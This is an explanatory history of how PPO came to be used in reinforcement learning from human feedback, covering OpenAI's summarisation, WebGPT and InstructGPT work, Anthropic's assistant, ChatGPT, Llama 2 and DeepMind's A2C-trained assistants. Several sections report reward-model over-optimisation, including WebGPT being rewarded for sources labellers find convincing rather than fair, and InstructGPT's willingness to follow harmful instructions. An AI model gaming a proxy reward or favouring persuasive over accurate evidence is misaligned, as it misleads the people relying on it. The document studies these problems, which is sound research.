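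The penalty can still be useful, because someone training on real human preferences has no gold score to show when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warned that the result might depend heavily on their settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. Even without the penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows the model's drift from its starting point. The researchers didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

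The formula also gives a reason for the repeated batches of 2020. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β d log k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it experimentally.

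The study's main weakness is that it used a model as the judge. The gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3, so they may have shared blind spots that people don't have. This kind of experiment also can't detect when the labels themselves are wrong, as they were in 2019. But the pattern doesn't depend on PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for PPO also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

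### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

Within days of the 2020 paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether PPO had contributed much, in a comment on the LessWrong forum thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). The comment described OpenAI's project as "two almost unrelated ideas". One was to collect comparisons and fit a model to them, which is ordinary supervised learning. The other was to use reinforcement learning to raise a score given to a whole text, which would work the same way with any score. The good results didn't show how much each idea had contributed.

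The blogger also asked why anyone needed the second idea. A language model's training already works token by token, and many human objections are about particular tokens. Someone who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the word "Canada" to be less likely there. OpenAI's method turns that objection into a judgement of the whole text, trains a reward model to predict such judgements, and relies on PPO and a critic to work out which token was at fault. Labellers could instead mark the bad token, and training could lower its probability directly.

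One reader replied that you would still need a way to turn people's marks into new probabilities, and that the proposal looked like OpenAI's method with a horizon of one token. nostalgebraist accepted that some versions would be this kind of reinforcement learning, with the marks as rewards and a KL penalty added. Those versions would still avoid the hardest part, dividing one final score among many tokens. Another reader wanted to drop PPO but keep the reward model, and follow its gradient to improve the text.

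The proposal to mark single tokens would work for an error such as a false capital city, but a summary that leaves out the main point of a post has no wrong token to mark. The 2020 policies improved most in coverage, so marking single tokens would probably have missed much of the gain. The broader suggestion, to train on the preferences without reinforcement learning, avoids this problem because it can also use comparisons of whole responses, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did in 2023.

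The best-of-N result also supports part of the objection. If selection and PPO give equally good summaries at the same reward, the quality came largely from the reward model, and PPO was one of several ways to use it. Readers in the discussion who tried to explain the improvement over 2019 credited the labels and the larger models. One of them noted that the KL penalty couldn't be the reason, because the 2019 project had also used it.

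nostalgebraist had a second complaint, about the baseline. The supervised model had imitated Reddit users, while the PPO policy had learned from the preferences of OpenAI's labellers, and apparently the same labellers judged the results. It was no surprise that they liked the policy better. A fairer test would have given the supervised model an equal amount of new, high-quality data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the gap and said that they couldn't afford to collect so many well-written summaries.

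### From posts to whole books

OpenAI ran that test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The same trained labellers wrote and compared summaries of passages from books, and the models had 6 billion parameters.

A model trained to imitate roughly 10,000 written summaries did about as well as one that imitated 5,000 and then had reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons. With twice as many labels in total, the model trained with reinforcement learning was clearly better. Comparisons were also quicker to collect, at about 1.8 minutes each, while a written summary took 6.5.

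This answers the complaint about the baseline, at least for passages of fiction. Once the supervised model was reasonably good, comparisons added something that more examples to imitate would not have. The experiment doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning was the best way to use the comparisons, because it tested the two together.

The larger aim was to train models on work that people can't easily check. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Wu and colleagues therefore divided each book into short passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each step it also saw summaries of the preceding text. A labeller judged one step at a time against the text the model had been given. Judging a step took less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole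 book.

The training followed the 2020 recipe and most of its settings. Most runs used a β of 0.02, and none exceeded 200,000 episodes. The critic again started as a copy of the reward model, which the team found helped learning. The largest models had 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as the largest Reddit summariser.

To test the models, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to have been in the training data. They gave just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent a 5. At this model size, reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation, but the summaries were still much worse on average than human-written ones and often read like lists of events. Summarising the books in passages also caused errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only the nearby text,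 summarised this as a marriage proposal.

Reinforcement learning on the higher levels of the process was disappointing. Models trained only on the opening part of each book summarised whole books about as well as models trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the drop and didn't rule out a bug or chance.

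They also found that policies lost variety as training went on. One came to favour summaries that opened by saying a character "reflects". So they started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model instead of the best policy so far, and measured the KL penalty from that model too.

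## 2021–2022: WebGPT and InstructGPT

By 2021, OpenAI had used PPO to train language models for only two writing tasks, continuing text in a given style and summarizing. Its next two projects covered far more. WebGPT answered questions by searching the web, and InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, followed whatever instructions customers typed. John Schulman worked on both.

In a 2022 interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Schulman explained why he had moved from benchmarks to human feedback. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, impressed him so much that he saw making such models useful as the next big problem. It contained a great deal of knowledge but was trained only to imitate text, so he expected a better objective to improve it a lot. He also thought that solving benchmarks skipped the hard question of where the reward comes from. Researchers can write a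 benchmark's reward as code, but outside a simulator people have to judge whether what the system did was good, and that gets harder as the tasks do.

Schulman added that the quality of the preference data often mattered more than the details of the algorithm. He agreed with the host's remark that people were still using PPO largely in its original form.

### A browser made of text

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The questions cover science, history and current events, and a good answer takes a paragraph or more.

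The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, the part of the web page currently in view, and a summary of its past actions, and then wrote one command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll up or down, jump to the top, go back, quote a passage, or stop browsing. Each step began with a new prompt, so the summary was the model's only record of its earlier actions. The program removed links to Reddit and Quora to stop the model from copying other people's answers.

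When WebGPT quoted a passage, it saved the text with the page's title and web domain. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on the number of commands or the amount of quoted text. If it had saved at least one quotation, the model then received the question and the quotations, and wrote an answer that cited the quotations by number.

The citations were mainly for the labellers, who often knew nothing about the topic. Instead of researching each claim, they only had to judge whether a reliable source among the quotations supported it or whether it was common knowledge. Comparing two answers still took about ten minutes. Labellers also rated aspects such as coherence and unsupported claims, but the reward model trained only on the final verdict of better, worse or equal, because the extra ratings didn't noticeably improve it. On the TalkRL podcast, Schulman called it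 frustrating that so much work produced so little information.

### One score for a whole search

In WebGPT, browsing and answering formed a single reinforcement learning episode. The reward model scored the finished answer with its references, and the model received no separate reward for useful searches. An episode could include up to 100 browsing commands, so it was harder to work out which actions had led to the score than it was in summarization.

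Nakano and colleagues made this easier by treating each command as one time step when they computed advantages, splitting long outputs such as answers into pieces of up to 64 tokens. They set GAE's λ to 0.95, as OpenAI had done for summaries, but the weights now shrank once per command instead of once per token. In an episode of 50 steps, the last step's δ counts towards the first command's advantage with a weight of about 0.08. If the weights had shrunk at every token, that weight would have been close to zero. Clipping and the KL penalty still applied to individual tokens, and the critic still made a forecast at each token.

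The team also noticed that answering explained slightly more of the variation in the final score than browsing, although it took far fewer steps. So after each full episode, they had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations, which roughly halved the number of samples the policy needed.

### Imitation, PPO and best-of-N

The project used four training methods on models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters:

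1. **Imitation.** People answered questions with a graphical version of the browser, and the model learned to predict their commands and answers. The team collected about 6,200 of these demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Without them, GPT-3 would not have known what a valid command looked like.
2. **Reward modelling.** A copy of the imitation model learned to score answers from about 16,000 comparisons. The team kept another 5,500 for evaluation.
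3. **PPO.** The imitation model trained against the reward model, with a KL penalty weighted by a β of 0.02.
4. **Best-of-N.** The reward model chose among 4, 16 or 64 complete attempts at a question, each with its own browsing.

The results for the largest model, with ties counted as half, were as follows.

| Method | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then PPO | Imitation alone | 58% |
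| Imitation, best of 64 | Imitation alone | 68% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | Answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | The top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

For the comparison with Reddit answers, the team removed all citations, hired new labellers and gave them much shorter instructions, so that the labellers wouldn't simply apply the project's own criteria.

Labellers preferred PPO to the baseline 58 percent of the time and best-of-64 to the same baseline 68 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.32 and 0.75. If these differences add up as the model assumes, labellers would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61 percent of the time.

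PPO also moved the model almost four times as far from its starting point as best-of-64 sampling did, for less than half the gain. The team stopped training the largest policy at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per episode, whereas the formula for best-of-N gives about 3.2 nats for 64 samples.

Nakano and colleagues left PPO out of the models they used for WebGPT's main results because combining it with best-of-N sampling gave little benefit over best-of-N alone. OpenAI had developed PPO, but its best question-answering system trained with human feedback at the time used best-of-N sampling instead.

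### Why PPO came second

Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations for why best-of-64 did better than PPO. Making 64 attempts may help simply because it uses more computation per question. It also lets the model visit many more sites and choose among the answers afterwards, which suits the web because nobody can tell in advance which link will be useful. A PPO policy has to commit to one search. Best-of-64 also avoids the careful tuning that PPO needs.

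Another explanation was that most of the reward model's training data came from imitation and best-of-N models. The reward model had probably learned to recognise those models' mistakes, but not the ones the PPO policy would make. That is a weakness of the experiment more than of PPO. In the summarisation project, OpenAI had collected new comparisons on the PPO policy's own output, and doing so here might have narrowed the gap.

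Combining PPO with best-of-N may have disappointed because both methods exploit the same errors in the reward model. PPO also makes the policy's output less varied, so best-of-N has less to choose from.

As with summaries, best-of-64 takes a lot of computation, since every question requires 64 browsing sessions. The team found PPO somewhat useful when little computation was available for each answer.

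Much of PPO's early advantage over imitation also disappeared when the team tuned the imitation model's number of training passes and sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). Comparing PPO with a weakly tuned imitation model would have considerably overstated PPO's advantage.

Most of PPO's settings needed no tuning. The team went through each batch only once, because computation was scarcer than samples, and used batches so large that a single round took hours. Smaller batches would have been quicker, but large ones were the easiest way to make clipping take effect, which it did on about 1 to 2 percent of tokens. Large batches also slowed the policy's drift at the start of training, so the exact value of β mattered less and the team could rely partly on stopping at the right time.

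On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best model's answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The model sometimes quoted very unreliable sites. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for choosing sources that labellers will find convincing, whether or not those sources represent the evidence fairly. Any method that raises the reward model's score, including best-of-N, encourages this.

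### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. When researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. A web page could plausibly continue that way, but the extra requests didn't help the person asking.

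In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method from the summarisation work to many kinds of request. Nearly half of the prompts were requests to write something, and others were for answering questions, brainstorming, chatting or rewriting text. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

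Most of the prompts came from people trying an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. That early model was trained only by imitation. To train it, the team had to ask labellers to write prompts, because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers did |
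|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 89% labellers, 11% customers | Wrote a good response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 20% labellers, 80% customers | Ranked 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | Customers only | Nothing |

About 40 contractors did the labelling, after a test of how well they recognised sensitive content and agreed with the researchers' rankings.

In the supervised stage, the team trained the models on the demonstrations 16 times. The models were overfitting after the first pass by the usual measure, which is how well a model predicts demonstrations it hasn't seen. The team continued because further passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

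### A small reward model for a large policy

Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 responses and 36 for 9. These pairs overlap, however, and each response appears in K − 1 of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model saw the same responses repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, with the loss

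loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

where the sum runs over the pairs, and r_w and r_l are the scores of the better and worse response in each. This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over one ranking. It also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine responses once and gets all 36 comparisons from those scores.

All the policies trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict the rankings better, but its training was less stable. This was also a problem for the critic, which again started as a copy of the reward model. In early experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies.

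The smaller size also greatly reduced the computing resources PPO needed. Training the largest policy involved a policy and a reference model of 175 billion parameters each, and a reward model and a critic of 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. If all four networks had been the same size, as in the summarisation project, the total would have been 700 billion.

### The PPO stage

Each PPO run lasted 256,000 episodes, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times. Training made one pass over each batch of 512 responses, split into eight minibatches, instead of the four passes used for summaries. A run therefore took 500 batches and 4,000 gradient steps. The clipping range was 0.2, β was 0.02, and there was no discounting.

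Schulman, PPO's inventor, told TalkRL that he wasn't a core contributor to InstructGPT, the project that led to ChatGPT. He had helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and some of the training details.

Schulman also explained why PPO, which needs fresh samples from the current policy, was practical here. Each customer prompt gets one response, which the reward model scores immediately, so new samples are easy to produce. The pretrained model is also already so good that the policy changes only a little. He expected to need a different method, probably a network that predicts Q(s, a), for long conversations with one reward at the end or for interacting with a real system that is hard to simulate. WebGPT was partly such a case, since its episodes had many steps on the live web, and PPO did less well there than best-of-N.

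### PPO-ptx and the loss of other skills

PPO made the models better at following instructions but worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to use models without this training.

Their remedy was to keep training the policy on ordinary text during PPO. They called the result PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to these models. PPO-ptx maximises

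E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + κ E[ log π(z) ]

- The first average is over customer prompts x and the policy's own responses y. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- The log-ratio term is the usual KL penalty, with the supervised model as the reference model.
- The last average is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. It rises when the policy gives real text a higher probability. The coefficient κ, set to 27.8, controls its strength. (The paper writes γ for this coefficient, but it has nothing to do with discounting.)

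The last term is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward or sampling. Unlike the supervised loss that Paulus and colleagues added in 2017, it uses text that the developer already has. For each minibatch, the program computed the PPO and pretraining gradients and took one step using their weighted sum. It used eight pretraining passages for every PPO episode.

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation from four sentences. "With examples" means the prompt included solved examples.

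| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU), with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

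With examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered most or all of the performance that PPO had lost, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without examples, it still scored well below GPT-3 on DROP. The supervised model was already almost as far below GPT-3 on that test, so PPO was not the main cause of the gap.

The team also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they computed the penalty relative to GPT-3 itself and raised β to as much as 2, a hundred times its normal value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, probably because the KL penalty only measures changes in the policy's responses to customer prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for translation, a policy can lose much of its ability in French with little increase in the penalty. The pretraining term covers all the kinds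 of text that GPT-3 learned from.

The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term. Human ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Gao and colleagues later found that a KL penalty achieved no more than early stopping, but InstructGPT's runs had a fixed length, so they needed another limit on optimisation. Longer training also brought back some of the benchmark losses. When the team doubled the length of a PPO-ptx run on the small model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

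Adding the pretraining term hardly changed which responses labellers preferred.

### What people preferred

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes. Between the 175-billion-parameter models, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. They still chose it 71 percent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples of following instructions.

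Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because it tried to do what they asked. Their preference doesn't show that the smaller model was as capable. On the HellaSwag benchmark, with no examples in the prompt, it scored 55 percent and GPT-3 scored 78 percent.

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. However, those customers had been using InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, at about the same rate as the labellers who had produced it.

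InstructGPT also did much better than models trained on public collections of language tasks. The team fine-tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

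### Supervised fine-tuning or PPO?

Supervised training and PPO both improved the models. Labellers liked GPT-3's outputs least, its outputs with a good prompt somewhat more, the supervised models' outputs more still, and the PPO models' outputs most. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest supervised model 73 percent of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each training stage contributed. InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and its 73 percent win rate over the supervised model corresponds to a difference of about 1.0. That leaves about 0.7 for supervised fine-tuning, or about 40 percent of the total gain. By this estimate, labellers would prefer the supervised model to GPT-3 about two times in three.

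The other 60 percent includes the effect of extra human data as well as that of PPO, because the PPO models benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the supervised models never used. This is the same problem that nostalgebraist had pointed out in the summarisation results. Ouyang and colleagues compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, but not with another way of using the same reward model, such as best-of-N, which had outperformed PPO in WebGPT.

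The reinforcement learning stage took much less compute than pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter model had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and PPO-ptx took 60, or 1.6 percent of the pretraining total. The updates for OpenAI Five, a far smaller network, had taken 770 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, more training of this kind was a better investment than a larger model.

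### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

The size of the gain on TruthfulQA is less certain. By an automatic measure, 25 percent of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69 percent for the largest InstructGPT model. But two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that this measure exaggerated the gains from PPO. In human evaluations, the improvement was smaller, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size.

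InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including harmful ones, so the toxicity of its output depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, there was no real difference. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic, and its largest model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

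### The limits its developers admitted

Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest weakness might be this willingness to follow harmful instructions. It came partly from the labels used to train the reward model. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those.

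InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and listed several theories. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The team suspected that its own instructions caused the hedging, because they told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. InstructGPT also struggled with requests with several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

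InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of a small group. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Usually only one of them judged each comparison, although two labellers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and the prompts came from customers admitted from OpenAI's waiting list, which began with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that these were the right people to decide how a model should behave.

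The InstructGPT paper left open whether PPO was the best way to use the data. It suggested trying expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from improved versions of its own output, or simply training the model to imitate some of the responses in the comparison data.

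## 2022–2024: How PPO became the default, and why

PPO spread beyond OpenAI before researchers had established whether it was the best way to use human preferences. Anthropic used it in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI used it again for ChatGPT that November. By July 2023, Meta's paper *Llama 2* described PPO as "the standard in RLHF literature". Meanwhile, DeepMind trained two assistants with a different actor-critic method.

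### Anthropic's assistant

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's first large RLHF project. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response when asking for help and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. The largest policy and reward model each had 52 billion parameters.

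The team wrote a long prompt that made the model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. This step, called context distillation, took the place of InstructGPT's initial training on human demonstrations. The team then followed the summarisation recipe of Stiennon and colleagues.

They said they used PPO "to stabilize RL training". They kept the usual KL penalty but set its coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and suspected that they didn't need it at all. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 between two responses raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 50 to only 52.5 percent. PPO's clipping, a small learning rate and the length of the run must therefore have been the main limits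 on how far the model drifted from its starting point.

Bai and colleagues found a simple pattern in their training runs. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They explained it with a small-change approximation. Let x measure how far the policy has moved. Near the starting point, the KL divergence grows as the square of the change, roughly a x². The reward grows roughly as b x, because nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward and it was unlikely to be at a peak already. Eliminating x gives

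reward gain ≈ (b / √a) √KL

They inferred that most of the training happened within the range where this approximation holds. Gao and colleagues later used the same square root in their formulas for over-optimisation.

Some PPO runs were unstable enough that the team had to cut them short. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilise, probably because almost all the comparisons involved text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had been trained on little text like the smaller models' output. The team made up to four passes over each batch because it had found that more passes usually gave more stable results. OpenAI had reduced its passes to one for WebGPT and InstructGPT.

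To look for over-optimisation, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models for PPO. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so this test can't detect mistakes that the two reward models shared.

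Fresh data helped a great deal. About once a week, the team showed crowdworkers its newest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To check that the gain didn't come just from having more data, the team trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from early models, while the second took a third of its comparisons from the newest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

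The evidence on PPO itself is weaker. In WebGPT, best-of-64 sampling had beaten PPO. Bai and colleagues judged "very roughly and heuristically" that their best policies did at least as well as best-of-64. But their best-of-64 results came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't overturn the WebGPT result.

Anthropic kept the procedure for training the initial helpful models in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a model's own.

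### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with PPO, using "the same methods as InstructGPT" with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. For the reward models, trainers ranked several alternatives to a message the chatbot had written. OpenAI then used PPO to train the policy, and repeated the process several times.

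The ChatGPT announcement gives no model size, PPO settings or measure of how much PPO improved on supervised training. It also doesn't mention the pretraining term of PPO-ptx, so only the phrase "the same methods" suggests that ChatGPT used that term.

OpenAI said ChatGPT was often too wordy, a side effect it attributed to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The 2020 models' summaries had grown longer for the same reason.

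John Schulman comes first in the ChatGPT announcement's list of contributors, which is not alphabetical. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, introduced him as the person who led ChatGPT's creation. So PPO's inventor, who had played only a supporting part in InstructGPT, led the team behind the product that made RLHF famous.

### Llama 2 used PPO last

Meta released the Llama 2 chat models in July 2023, with weights that anyone could download. It trained five successive versions, called RLHF-V1 to V5, as new human comparisons arrived. Up to V4, it used no PPO. Instead, it sampled several answers to each prompt from the current model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. This method applies best-of-N during training rather than when the model answers users, so they don't have to wait for many samples.

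*Llama 2* describes the difference between best-of-N fine-tuning and PPO as one of breadth and depth. Best-of-N fine-tuning samples many answers to each prompt from the same model. PPO samples only one answer per prompt, but it updates the policy after each batch, so each new batch benefits from what the policy learned from the previous one. Repeating best-of-N fine-tuning with an updated model makes the two methods more alike.

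Best-of-N fine-tuning made V3, which learned only from V2's samples, worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. The team fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They ran the sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its selected answers.

In the last stage, they applied PPO to the model that best-of-N fine-tuning had produced. Each round used 512 responses and eight gradient steps, and a run lasted 200 to 400 rounds. For the largest model, a round took about 330 seconds, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours. Generating text was initially about 20 times slower than it should have been, because the software had split the model's weights across machines. They sped it up by gathering the weights on each machine before every round of generation.

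Meta's own reward models scored its chat models above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta began using PPO. Those reward models may favour policies trained against them, and the lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. Still, much of the improvement had already come from best-of-N fine-tuning, even though Meta called PPO the standard.

### DeepMind's alternative

In 2022, DeepMind built two assistants that learned from human comparisons and trained both with A2C, the actor-critic method that had been tested against PPO on Atari games. A2C takes one gradient step on each batch, essentially the same as PPO's first, and then discards the data. It doesn't need PPO's clipping, which only restrains later steps on the same batch.

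The first assistant, GopherCite, answered questions with a word-for-word quotation from a web page as evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, first by supervised learning and then with A2C. They put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and combined A2C with best-of-N sampling. The table shows how often people found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation.

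| Method | Short factual questions | "Explain Like I'm Five" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| A2C, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| A2C, best of 64 (left) or 16 (right) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

With one answer per question, A2C added about ten points on both sets. On short questions, supervised training with best-of-64 scored higher than A2C with best-of-64, though the 90 percent confidence intervals, roughly six points either way, overlap. Menick and colleagues noted that WebGPT's results were similar and, like its developers, suspected that the samples had become less varied. They had also trained A2C mostly on the longer questions, where it kept its advantage. Since the same weakness appeared with both A2C and PPO, it probably comes from training hard against a reward model.

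The second assistant, DeepMind's Sparrow, held conversations and followed a list of rules, such as not giving medical advice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes its training algorithm as A2C, "or equivalently REINFORCE with baseline". The policy wrote both sides of many of its training conversations, and each message was a separate episode with one reward at the end.

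To fit five 70-billion-parameter models in memory, the Sparrow team froze the bottom 64 layers, shared them across the models, and trained separate copies of only the top 16. Combining reinforcement learning with choosing the best of eight responses gave the best results, both in people's preferences and in resistance to users who tried to make Sparrow break its rules.

Sparrow's developers also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm that, like TRPO, limits the KL divergence of each update. It needed more computation and did not improve performance significantly. Of all these projects' experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether language models need the kind of protection that PPO offers, and it suggests that they don't. However, it was one trial on one system, and it tested V-MPO rather than PPO itself.

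These assistants' results can't show which algorithm is better, because the labs used different base models, questions, instructions and labellers, and each chose its own measure of success. In later controlled comparisons, simpler methods often matched PPO.

### Testing the explanations

The most technical explanation is that PPO keeps updates small and training stable. Bai and colleagues gave this as their reason, and the 2017 robot experiments had shown that unrestrained updates could be disastrous. But, as Schulman had pointed out, a pretrained language model needs only small changes, and Anthropic's square-root pattern supports this. If so, training should be easy to keep stable, whether with PPO or a simpler method. In WebGPT, clipping affected only 1 to 2 percent of tokens. Stability was a sensible reason to choose PPO in 2022, but these projects don't show that stable training required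 it.

Schulman and his colleagues had tried alternatives that turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning by having a model predict good sequences of actions. When TalkRL's host asked about these methods, Schulman said they had done worse on the problems his group tried. He gave no figures and didn't say whether those problems involved human feedback.

Any ability of PPO to cope with noisy human judgments is unlikely to have mattered much to its adoption, because of how RLHF is structured. People's disagreements affect the reward model, which learns from thousands of comparisons and averages out much of the noise. The reward model then gives a particular response the same score every time, whether the score is used by PPO, A2C or best-of-N. Schulman thought that a large noisy dataset could be as good as a smaller clean one. He worried more about consistent biases, such as a taste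 for long answers, and PPO does not protect against these.

People who moved between companies brought some of the knowledge with them. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had worked on both the 2017 clip comparisons and the GPT-2 project at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure for Bai and colleagues' project, and Brown led the engineering. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse implemented PPO there. Bai and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on human feedback at OpenAI, for comments on the draft of their paper.

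But this explanation is less convincing because two other researchers moved between OpenAI and DeepMind, and each lab kept its own algorithm. Geoffrey Irving was an author of OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, which used PPO, and then helped design GopherCite's training at DeepMind, which used A2C. Jacob Menick also helped design GopherCite's training and is later listed among the contributors to ChatGPT, which was trained with PPO.

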